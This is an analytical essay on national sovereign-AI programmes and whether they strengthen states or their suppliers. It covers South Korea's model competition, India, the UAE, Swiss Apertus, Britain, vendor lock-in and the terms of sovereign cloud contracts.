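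Whether France or the United States extracted more for its size depends on which investment is counted. In February 2025 Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment, which he presented as France's answer to Stargate. Wang mentions this plan in the text but leaves it out of the comparison table, which lists a little over €10 billion for France. The €109 billion is about 3.7 per cent of France's annual output, while Stargate's $500 billion is about 1.7 per cent of America's. If announced investment counts as extraction, France extracted more relative to its economy. If only public money counts, the $500 billion drops out of the American figure, and Wang gives no total for the federal research programmes that remain.

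The smaller sums are also doubtful. Wang writes that the "proposed" French fund "mobilized" €10 billion, but a proposed fund hasn't mobilised any money yet. The article doesn't break down Singapore's $10 billion. The only sum in the Singapore case itself is about $52 million for the national language model project, or about half a percent of that total.

Wang's own remark that direct extraction remains limited would probably support a rating of "moderate", and the country under the most pressure would then no longer lead on extraction. The coercive rating is much better supported, because the government imposed its export controls despite objections from American chip companies.

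### What became of the institutions

The US government had dropped some of the measures on Wang's list before the article came out in November 2025. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework to control the spread of advanced chips and models worldwide. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the framework, days before companies had to comply, so the government never used it. Executive Order 14141 made federal land available for AI data centres. Trump revoked it in July, but his new order to speed up permits still offers federal land. Wang also lists the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence among the bodies that inform American policy, although it closed in October 2021.

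The NSF, which Wang credits with both extractive and delivery capacity, nearly lost much more. For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut its budget by more than half while sparing AI research, but Congress refused most of the cut. The request fits poorly with a theory of state-building, because the government with the sharpest sense of rivalry tried to shrink the agency that funds much of the country's basic science. It fits better with a narrower theory, in which competition moves resources towards AI without making the state as a whole larger or more capable.

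France has added AI computing capacity but created few new organisations. The national research agency CNRS announced in May 2025 that it had quadrupled the AI resources of the Jean Zay supercomputer, which is solid evidence that the state can deliver projects. INESIA, the AI evaluation institute that Wang treats as a new institution, coordinates existing public bodies and has no legal personality. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, likewise finds that France lacks centralised AI governance and has spread the work across existing bodies. This may be a sensible way to run AI policy, but researchers who count every new name as a new organisation will overestimate how much the state has grown.

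Brazil has not passed its main AI legislation. Wang refers to "Law No. 21" as the start of Brazilian AI regulation, but the article's reference list gives it as a bill, and it never became law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a Brazilian AI bill still in committee this August, along with bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. Brazil's data protection authority has gained power, however. In September 2025 President Lula issued a provisional measure turning it into a full regulatory agency, alongside a new law to protect children online. If the agency later supervises AI companies well, that will have little to do with competition with foreign powers.

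Singapore has gone furthest in giving AI policy a lasting place in government. Its 2026 budget announced a National AI Council chaired by the prime minister. Clingendael says Singapore picks niches where it can keep an advantage, especially safety, standards and testing. It thinks other countries could learn from how much Singapore has done with limited resources.

### Rivals or neighbours?

Governments have reasons to adopt an AI strategy besides fear of a rival. Drawing on earlier work about how policies spread, Singh, Dua and Shehu's *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance* lists competition alongside learning from policies that worked elsewhere, emulation of admired governments, and coercion by a more powerful state. Any of these can produce a strategy with the word "sovereignty" in it, but only fear of losing ground to a rival clearly supports Wang's mechanism.

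The timing of national AI strategies suggests that governments copied one another a good deal. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) counts 95 national strategies by the end of 2025, up from 68 three years earlier. Canada published what most people regard as the first in 2017, when it had no dangerous neighbour. Colombia and Argentina had strategies two years before Brazil, though neither faced an obvious AI rival. The strategies are also similar in content. Of the 74 that the study coded in detail, 71 support national AI research and 68 support ethical use. Because nearly every government adopts these goals, they are weak evidence of which governments feel threatened.

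Singh and colleagues measure this similarity with a computer model that treats each strategy as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They then calculate how far apart two mixtures are, using a measure called the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of topic $i$ in the two strategies. Identical mixtures score 0, and strategies with no topics in common score 1. A strategy split equally between education and health is 0.54 away from one entirely about education. Because the results depend on choices such as the number of topics, the team built thousands of models and kept the topics that recurred across them.

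*Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) summarises the team's findings on more than 70 countries' strategies. The United States and China each have a distinct strategy, concerned with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. Most other countries' strategies resemble those of their neighbours or partners. EU countries try to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, while Latin American countries build on their existing digital infrastructure. Spain appears in both the EU and Latin American groups, and the World Bank's approach has much in common with those of many developing countries.

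This pattern suggests that Wang's theory may describe the two largest powers better than everyone else. Two governments with similar problems could arrive at similar wording separately, so the pattern does not prove copying. But if fear of foreign rivals were the main force everywhere, we would expect the most threatened countries to use similar wording, wherever they are. Spain's resemblance to Latin America seems much more likely to come from shared language and old ties.

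Ideology seems to affect what governments promise more than whether they make a plan. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compared the goals of democratic and authoritarian governments and found that research and data access were the most widely accepted goals overall. Singh and colleagues find that China and more pluralist states both encourage basic science, but that Chinese policies emphasize dialogue and human rights less. The effects of wealth and rivalry are harder to separate, because rich countries have more to spend and often more ambitious rivals.

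A strategy may also be addressed to investors, voters or allies. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021), in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence?*, therefore read national plans as signals that a government may send to make an impression. The Brookings analysis includes a category for plans that unintentionally send false information, as when a government promises to use anonymised public data and then fails to do so. Wang's method has trouble with such plans because true and false signals of strength look the same in the document.

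CSET's comparison of China, India, the United States, France and Singapore has the same weakness, since it also relies on national documents and leaders' statements. It sorts the countries by motive. China and the United States mainly pursue their national interest, France wants technological sovereignty, and India combines both motives with soft power, meaning influence through culture and values.

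The two studies disagree about Singapore. CSET identifies soft power as the government's main motive, quoting its strategy to "connect to global networks" and "pool resources among the like-minded". Wang reads the same government as mobilising for survival. Both readings have some support in the documents, which suggests that a researcher can find rivalry in an official strategy even if rivalry wasn't the main reason for it. CSET does support Wang's point that governments with different aims use similar means, since all five governments are building some layers of the AI stack at home. But it doesn't rate state capacity, and many of its examples of domestic strength are companies.

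### Does a strategy change the state?

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They tracked countries' scores on the United Nations' index of digital government for the three years before and after each country adopted its first national AI strategy. They compared the changes with those in countries that had no strategy, which controls for fixed differences between countries and trends that affect all of them. The effects were small and statistically uncertain. In a separate analysis of roughly 495 observations from 177 countries, earlier gains in AI readiness did little to predict later gains in digital government.

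This is only mild evidence against the theory. The data end in 2023, before most of the funding for sovereign AI, and the UN updates its index only every two years. Because the index measures online services, internet connections and education, it also wouldn't reflect a new export-control office. Still, if AI strategies quickly improved government in general, the data should probably show some sign of it.

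The same study compared countries at a single point in time and found that AI readiness matched digital government very closely. This is partly because the two indices measure some of the same things, and perhaps partly because capable states are better at AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) followed countries over time and found that human capital, which is mostly education, tended to rise before the concentration of AI talent did. Although an educated population is not the same as a strong state, this is the order Weiss would expect, with capacity coming before AI.

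### What a fair test would measure

Counting laws and institutions would not be enough to show that states are growing stronger. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 governments, but evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of the cases it examined, and 45 per cent in the Global South. In 70 countries the implementation included training courses and workshops, which are useful but are not the kind of state-making Tilly described.

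*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets a higher standard. It checks for a permanent body or post with responsibility for AI, a published budget, and binding rules on the government's own use of AI, and it also considers inspections and corrective action. Researchers could apply similar criteria to Wang's four capacities, but they would also need to check whether the permanent body has staff. The mapping of twenty middle powers records which organisations have a mandate, but it could not establish whether they have the specialists, money or technical skill to carry it out.

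The simplest measure of staff is the number of filled posts, taken from payrolls or audited accounts and split between new employees and officials on loan from elsewhere. The split would show how many people coordinating bodies such as INESIA add. How long specialists stay also matters, because an agency that loses the engineers it trains to companies such as Nvidia isn't building much capacity of its own.

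Researchers should record separately the money that a government has announced, the legislature has approved, officials have contracted and officials have paid out. They should list private investment in its own column and note any subsidy or guarantee that helped attract it. Stargate would then appear as private spending as the companies built the data centres, and the French fund would appear only once someone put money into it.

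To show that a state has coercive capacity, researchers need evidence of enforcement. For export controls, that means licences refused, smuggling cases brought and penalties collected. For regulators, it means inspections and orders that companies obeyed. Tran proposes a good test of informational capacity, which is whether a ministry can evaluate an AI system without relying on its supplier. To find out whether capacity built through AI policy strengthens the rest of the state, researchers would also have to look outside that field, at tax collection or the time it takes to process a benefit claim.

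They would also need a measure of rivalry that doesn't come from AI strategies, such as a country's military disputes or its neighbours' defence spending before 2017. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could serve as the dividing line, because it reached almost every government at the same time. They could then compare how much staff, spending and enforcement changed afterwards in countries with similar incomes but different levels of threat. South Korea and Spain, for example, are about equally rich per person, but South Korea faces a military threat from North Korea. If South Korean agencies grew much faster, rivalry would be a plausible reason, but so would the need to protect the country's large chip industry. The test would therefore need other pairs in which neither country makes advanced chips.

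## What have national AI programmes produced so far?

By June 2026, governments outside the United States and China were backing 184 sovereign AI projects, according to a detailed public list kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. These governments have installed a lot of chips and paid for some good models, but there is still little evidence of how many people use them.

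### What the index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project if it passes three tests. The government must have committed itself in a document, such as a law or a contract, and contributed something, such as money, land or computing time. The project's stated aim must be to treat domestic AI as a strategic asset for the country's security, economy or culture. The project must also involve a real investment in infrastructure, models or data. If its budget is public, that means at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS set these minimums low to avoid confusing a country's wealth with its ambition.

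The list leaves out the United States and China, regulations with no investment behind them, and partnerships that have not gone beyond a press release. It also leaves out governments that only buy commercial AI services for routine use, so it covers the capacity governments build for AI but little of what they gain by using it.

In January 2023 CNAS could find only one sovereign AI project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 across 67 countries. India has the most, with 11, while two in five of the countries have just one. The first half of 2026 added 41 projects, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 added in the previous six months.

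Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Infrastructure's share is still growing, and it accounted for 80 per cent of new projects in early 2026. This is perhaps because a government can buy a computing cluster but not a ready-made archive of its own records and literature.

### Announced money and spent money

Investment is much more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

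CNAS's totals combine actual spending with approved budgets, signed contracts, signals of intent and roadmaps, because government documents often don't distinguish them. If a government announces a data centre and then abandons it before ordering any chips, the full price can still count towards its total. The totals also leave out some working projects. Poland's Helios supercomputer has 440 advanced Nvidia chips, but it isn't counted because its budget isn't public. Part of the Emirati and Japanese lead may reflect a willingness to publish large numbers.

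CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is almost $900,000 per chip, about three times what South Korea has budgeted per chip for a newer generation, so the budget presumably covers a good deal besides chips.

South Korea has an even wider gap between announced investment and the public budget. In July 2026 it announced $919 billion of data-centre investment. Three private groups will build the first phase, and Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, expect much of the capacity to go to the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They put the government's budget for its national model competition at about $350 million, less than a two-thousandth of the announced investment.

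### South Korea's knockout competition

South Korea's government launched a competition in June 2025 to build a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Fifteen groups of companies applied, and the government chose five. Judges were to eliminate one team roughly every six months until two remained at the end of 2026.

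The government helped the teams with computing, data and staff. For the first round it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, and gave them to the other three. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only the start-up Upstage accepted.

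The ministry also required originality, so teams could use open-source designs but had to train from fresh weights. Naver had taken its encoders, the parts that convert images and sound into a form the language model can use, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry disqualified Naver for this in January 2026 and also eliminated NC AI, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Kan and colleagues say the rule on borrowed parts was unclear until the teams had submitted their models. That was hard on Naver, but enforcing the rule against one of the country's biggest technology companies is better evidence of coercive capacity than most national strategies provide. Naver chose not to reapply, and a small start-up, Motif Technologies, took the spare place.

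SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, shows what a team could do in about four months. It has 519 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many small sub-networks of which only a few work on each token. As a result, it uses only 33 billion parameters at a time. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) works out how much computation the team could afford with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips running for 75 days:

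$$C = 1{,}024 \times 75 \times 86{,}400 \times (3.84 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24}$$

The third number is the seconds in a day, and the fourth is how many calculations each chip was expected to do per second. SK Telecom later increased the number of chips to 1,536 and trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens. According to CNAS, the company obtained the chips itself, so the public budget understates what the model cost.

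The second entry, A.X K2, is larger, at 688 billion parameters, and scored over 30 percentage points higher on some tests. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also shows that computing power was limited. The team planned around 512 newer chips for about 70 days, and had time to train on only about half of the roughly 16.2 trillion tokens of text it had collected.

### How the best model lost

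In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the highest benchmark scores. The ministry said the model was less usable and harder to apply (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). Motif objected and asked for the full results, which the ministry then published. The Korean news site iNews24 reported them in *Science Ministry Discloses Detailed Scores* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026). The table combines these results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. The index scores come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026).

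| Team and model | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (out of 40) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The Intelligence Index counted for only 25 of the 100 marks, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage was worth about two and a half marks. Motif scored five marks fewer than SK Telecom in the user tests.

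Kan and colleagues find the result baffling. Motif has fewer than 30 employees, and they estimate that it spent about $15 million on computing for Motif 3, including experiments. The model still beat the best American open-weight models on the index. They object that the user tests were not blind, so testers may have preferred famous companies, and that expert criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favour large firms. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis whether Motif had trained its model to do well on the tests, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to Ahn (2026), in iNews24's *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*. This finding weakens one possible defence of the ministry, that such training explains the model's score.

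The government used one competition to seek both the most capable Korean model and one that Koreans would use, but these aims favoured different teams. If capability mattered most, the government eliminated the wrong team, but a telephone company with a large customer base has an obvious advantage in getting people to use its model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

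### A second Korean programme

In October the ministry announced a separate project to build a frontier model. The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion), about ten times the original competition's budget, and companies will have to match that investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won should pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would take a stake in the project and share any returns with the public. The Korea Development Bank, a long-established state lender, will review the investment. South Korea is relying on an existing institution, which fits Weiss's view that capacity comes before competition better than it fits Wang's.

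The second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained the change to reporters by saying that 1,000 chips per team would not be enough to catch up, and that the companies agreed the country should stop spreading its resources thinly. In Ahn's *The Foundation Model Project Will Continue* (2026), Ryu calls it unrealistic to try to compete equally with the richest American companies, and hopes to come close to China's best models instead.

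On one measure this is almost the original target, although it sounds like a retreat. By November the best American model scored 63 on the Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model scored 60, about 95 per cent as much. The best Korean score was still 47, about 75 per cent of the American score, and it belonged to Motif, which the ministry had eliminated. Motif may still return, because the new project is open to companies outside the competition.

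The original competition continues, with more emphasis on industry-specific models. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the choice of the two finalists has slipped to February 2027 and that the frontier project should start the following month.

Foreign AI apps are popular in South Korea, where about 91 per cent of AI app users used ChatGPT in October, according to figures in Ahn's *The Last Golden Time to Catch Up with the AI Leaders* (2026). The number of people using the Claude app each month had grown fifteenfold in a year, to 2.1 million. Poor Korean in domestic models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they now do well in the language. In Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company's model scores 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for its predecessor. It roughly equals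 a Chinese model more than six times its size.

On 15 December, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch free AI services that run on domestic models, as part of a government attempt to win users directly. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that the services will include agents connected to government systems as well as ordinary chatbots. Of the three companies, only SK Telecom still leads a team in the national competition.

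### India and the United Arab Emirates

India put more of its programme into shared computing. The IndiaAI Mission began in 2024, and Chatham House puts the cost of the country's sovereign AI strategy at $1.25 billion. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the mission's computing facility had 38,000 chips by early 2026, all from American firms. A Korean team in the second round had around 768. The comparison is rather unfair, because the Indian chips are not reserved for one model, but it shows that India's government could deliver hardware in large quantities.

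The government also supports Sarvam, a family of models for text, speech and images, intended to cover all 22 of India's official languages. Schools and health services have begun to use it. Rural patients can seek medical advice and book appointments through WhatsApp, even over a slow connection. Joshi gives no user numbers or test results, so it is unclear whether this is a national service or a collection of pilots. If many patients use it, Sarvam will have improved public services as well as India's ability to make models. India's efforts to manufacture semiconductors and expand its data centres have had limited results so far.

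The UAE has far more money per person and a less clearly defined programme. Joshi cites a report that it has spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024, but this includes investments abroad, so it is not a budget for domestic capacity. The programme's main vehicle is G42, a technology group chaired by national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed. G42's open-weight models include Jais, which specialises in Arabic, and K2 Think. Joshi also credits G42 with Falcon, but Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute developed that series.

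The clearest planned use is in government. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud opened in November 2025 to run official and regulated work without sending sensitive data abroad. Oracle, the American company that operates it, says it will help the emirate become the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027, though it is unclear how to judge whether that target has been met. Joshi concludes that the United Arab Emirates has yet to fully realise its sovereign ambitions, even though it has negotiated access to advanced American chips and agreed to build a supercomputer in India.

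### A Swiss model with a small job

Switzerland's Apertus is a more modest project with a better-defined use. The country's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre trained the model from scratch and released it in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. CNAS counts 21 national projects of this kind, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. In August, it judged that all of them were far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of the models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

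The canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's open-weight models. A canton that can't send its documents to an outside company can't use a better model that is only available over the internet, so Apertus did not have to compete with the best systems.

The canton could have run Llama on its own machines too, so confidentiality doesn't fully explain why it chose Apertus. Apertus also had to be better than the other models Ticino could control, and CNAS doesn't say whether the canton had fine-tuned Llama in the same way. The example is therefore stronger evidence for having a model that an office can adapt and run itself than for training one from scratch. Training one does, however, give Switzerland researchers who know how to do it.

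### Canada and Britain

Canada's "AI for All" strategy, which Prime Minister Mark Carney released in June 2026 to reduce the country's reliance on American technology companies, is still mostly a statement of intent. *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) reports that the government promised to treat AI as critical infrastructure, on a par with energy and defence. Six months is too soon to expect new data centres, but the government could by then have made an official responsible for what happens when a critical AI service fails. That would be a reasonable early sign that it is acting on its promise.

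Britain has chosen to invest in companies. Ministers promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, which the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (January 2026) described as newly established, with a mission to help British AI firms grow in critical parts of the supply chain. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) had already presented public computing power as part of Britain's "sovereign capability".

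The unit addresses a real problem in Britain, the loss of AI companies and researchers. Google bought London's DeepMind, which had become one of the world's leading AI laboratories, for about $500 million in 2014, and Chatham House thinks researchers then steadily left Britain and its universities. A public investor could help the next such company stay independent, though it may take a decade to find out whether it does. Payments to companies would be an early sign of progress, but a better sign would be companies staying in Britain after receiving foreign offers.

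Britain has produced more than the new unit. CNAS lists it with India, South Korea and Taiwan among the few places with working programmes in computing, models and data.

### From launch to use

A programme is more likely to find users when it starts with a job that foreign services do badly or cannot do. Ticino's translators needed to keep documents private. Sarvam's patients may speak a language that the leading models handle poorly, and many have slow connections. These needs were a reason to choose the domestic model even if a foreign one scored higher on general tests.

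It is harder to attract users to a general-purpose chatbot, because they have to give up one they already like. Making it free may not help much when ChatGPT also has a free version. The connection to government systems could help more. If a Korean service can fill in a benefit claim and submit it, people may use it for that and keep ChatGPT for everything else. But this depends on ministries having good digital records and letting an AI agent work with them, which the model's developers can't ensure on their own.

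Chatham House argues that sovereign AI will probably fail without public trust and wide adoption. That is true of programmes meant to improve services or raise growth, but it is too strict for those meant as insurance against losing access to foreign models. Low everyday use would not make such a domestic model a failure. A government would still need to practise switching to it, because a model that nobody has used or updated for two years is unlikely to work well in an emergency.

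Official labels don't show whether anyone uses a system. CNAS calls a project "operational" when its services are at least partly available. That is a sensible rule for a worldwide index, but a project can meet it without having any users. Governments could easily publish better information, such as how many people use a service each month and how many return. The University of Cape Town has come close by forecasting user numbers for a shared computing project with a grant of only about $4.2 million. It expects about 100 users in the first year and 300, from at least five institutions, by the third.

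## Do the programmes strengthen governments or their suppliers?

The state-making theory assumes that a government that pays for AI capacity ends up with it. A rival view is that the money mostly builds up companies, many of them foreign, and leaves the state as their customer. Both can be true of the same project, because a tax office may get a much better system while its supplier gets a client that can no longer switch to a competitor. How much each gains usually depends on the contract.

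### Where the parts come from

CNAS checked more than 170 of the infrastructure and model projects in its index for foreign partners. More than three-fifths have at least one disclosed partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of the projects checked have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

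The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April 2026. Governments may be disclosing less rather than becoming more independent. Most of the new projects are for infrastructure, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

Of the roughly 63 model projects, 25 name the model they started from. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of them, ahead of models from France's Mistral, Google and Alibaba. Another 21 were trained from scratch, and the origins of the remaining 17 or so are unknown. Llama therefore leads among governments willing to name their base model, and some may be less willing to name a Chinese one.

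Counting a project's partners doesn't show who runs it or who learns from running it. France spent €25 million extending its Adastra supercomputer with a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine that uses AMD chips. Both companies are American, but French public bodies own and run the machine, so public employees learn to operate a supercomputer. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud also counts as having an American partner. A government department owns it, but Oracle operates it and the consultancy Deloitte helped set it up, so Oracle's staff presumably do much of the learning.

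### Firms as gatekeepers

*Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) applies Mann's term "infrastructural power" to companies. In Weymouth's sense, a firm has this power when it controls the technical foundations of AI and can therefore decide who uses AI systems and on what terms.

Nvidia is the clearest case of supplier power. It dominates the market for AI chips, and most developers write their programs for CUDA, its programming interface. Moving that code to another company's chips can mean rewriting a lot of it, so Nvidia's technical choices constrain developers around the world much as a regulation would. Cloud companies decide who may rent their machines, and OpenAI restricts access to its most advanced models through its licence terms.

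Weymouth calls AI firms "digital warlords". Historical warlords flourished where institutions were weak and remained independent even when rulers made deals with them. AI firms compete for scarce chips, talent and energy, and trade access to their systems for cheap electricity or investment in data centres. Weymouth acknowledges that the firms don't rule populations by force. But governments can't fully control them, and often respond by forming selective alliances with firms and other states, which Weymouth calls techno-blocs.

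The comparison with warlords works better for Ecuador than for the United States, which restricts Nvidia's exports despite the company's lobbying. A small customer state has no such power over Nvidia. It can turn to a competitor, but as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, the most viable competitors are also American.

### Sovereignty as a product

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* examines Nvidia's blog posts about sovereignty from 2019 to 2025, along with material from the large cloud and model companies, and argues that these sellers are coming to define what sovereignty means. For example, cloud companies used to present encryption as a privacy tool and now also present it as a "sovereignty control". Nvidia offers governments control over AI in their countries, but it also offers businesses "self-sovereign AI", partly to help them deal with government scrutiny. A government and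 a company can't both have final authority over the same data, and the marketing doesn't make clear which of them has it.

Buying one product can also commit a government to buying others. Nvidia's guide to building sovereign models prominently features the company's NeMo software. NeMo is open source, but using it in a working service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licensing a cluster of 4,000 chips would cost a government $18 million a year.

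### What oil producers won

The same paper compares today's AI companies with the American and British oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The oil companies also described their work as a partnership in national modernisation. Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to help tell that story in Saudi Arabia.

The first oil contracts were concessions, which gave a company exclusive rights over a territory in return for payments to the territory's government. Iran repeatedly fought the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, over profits and labour. The company often answered with a new formula for calculating royalties. A better formula could bring Iran more money, but the company kept control of the oil while the two sides argued over formulas.

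A United Nations resolution of 1962 declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and in the 1970s new kinds of contract replaced the concessions. Nationalisation gave governments ownership, but producing countries still depended on foreign expertise. Their workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Governments often had little more than token authority over the companies because they lacked people who could examine what the companies were doing.

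Oil producers gained most when they acted together. In 1973 they coordinated their production policies, and prices roughly quadrupled within months. The coordination worked because importers needed oil every day and couldn't quickly replace it. Western governments began to worry about their own sovereignty.

The comparison has a large flaw, which the paper acknowledges. Oil companies came for a resource the host country already had, whereas AI companies bring the valuable resource with them. Most states that buy AI are therefore more like oil importers, and the companies that design and make the chips are more like oil producers. Host countries can still trade things such as land, electricity and money. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Iceland offered OpenAI high-quality Icelandic-language data in return for access.

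AI equipment also ages much faster than an oilfield. A field that a government took over in the 1970s could produce for decades. The Vera Rubin chips that South Korea plans to buy are two generations newer than those SK Telecom used for its first contest model in late 2025. Models also become outdated quickly, which is partly why Singapore's SEA-LION team kept changing the model it built on. A government that seized a foreign company's data centre would gain one generation of equipment and damage its reputation with the firms that sell the next.

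Fast ageing helps buyers in one way, because a government that has to replace its chips every few years gets regular chances to bargain or change supplier. Iran's original concession of 1901, by contrast, was meant to last sixty years. A government can use these chances only if its software and staff can move to another supplier's products.

After nationalisation, Aramco began to score its suppliers on how much they trained and paid Saudis and how much research they did in the country. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* suggests measuring AI suppliers similarly, and separating training in one vendor's tools from training in more general skills. Nvidia, for example, has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. That figure would be more useful alongside a count of those who could also build a system on another company's chips.

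### What an "AI factory" hands over

Nvidia and the European Union both use the term "AI factory", but they mean different things by it. Nvidia's version is a ready-made computing centre, with chips, networking and software that already work together. It can take as little as 90 days to install. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found such projects in 25 countries, often run by the national telephone company. The buyer gets equipment on its own soil and a local operator. Nvidia keeps the chip designs and much of the software, and moving to AMD or Intel would mean extensive rewriting of code. (Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS have all given money to the Stanford institute that published this assessment, although it is fairly critical of them.)

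The EU's AI factories are public supercomputers with services for researchers and companies. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2024), the EU body that buys these machines, decided that it would own the new ones and entrust their operation to a host institution. An earlier agreement for a mid-sized machine, quoted in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples*, transfers EuroHPC's share to the host once the machine has fully depreciated. The machine may not be worth much by then, but the host's engineers will have years of experience running it.

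The EU gives companies a bigger role in its planned "gigafactories". EuroHPC and the participating countries will choose the companies through joint procurement, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *FAQs AI gigafactories*. *Presentation of the AIGF Call for Tenders*, a set of slides for bidders, describes a framework contract with each winner under which public funding begins only after officials accept the first installation. This leaves more of the construction risk with the company.

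OpenAI sells governments access to its models without promising ownership. Meinhardt and colleagues count 18 national projects under its OpenAI for Countries initiative. Partners can adapt the models to local needs and in some cases host them in their own countries, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. They also depend on OpenAI's plans, as Britain found when the company shelved its Stargate UK project this year.

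### A sovereign cloud contract, clause by clause

American cloud companies sell three main kinds of sovereign cloud. In the simplest, the American company runs everything but adds technical controls, such as letting customers keep the encryption keys. In the second, a local company operates the American technology. In France, S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, uses Microsoft's. The third is a separate system on the customer's premises or in a secure facility, sometimes with no internet connection, mainly for defence and intelligence work.

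The European Sovereign Cloud from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, falls between the first two. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, but only staff based in the EU may run it. AWS (2025) published an addendum for the service that supplements its standard worldwide customer agreement.

| Term | What the customer gets | What AWS keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Its own data | The data centres, the software and the operating company |
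| Data access | Storage in the EU; AWS staff elsewhere have no technical means of access | The right to hand over data under a binding government order, after challenging any order that conflicts with EU law |
| Operators | EU citizens or residents who work in the EU | Their employment |
| Price | 30 days' notice of an increase | The right to raise it |
| Audit | A copy of a yearly security report, under a confidentiality agreement | The choice of auditor, and the right to refuse a different kind of audit |
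| Closure | 12 months' notice before the region closes, unless the law requires otherwise | The right to end one customer's contract with 30 days' notice |
| Exit | Usually 30 days to retrieve data, once it has paid its bills | The software that the customer's services depend on |
| Failure | Damages of up to 12 months' fees | No liability for an unavailable service beyond set credits |

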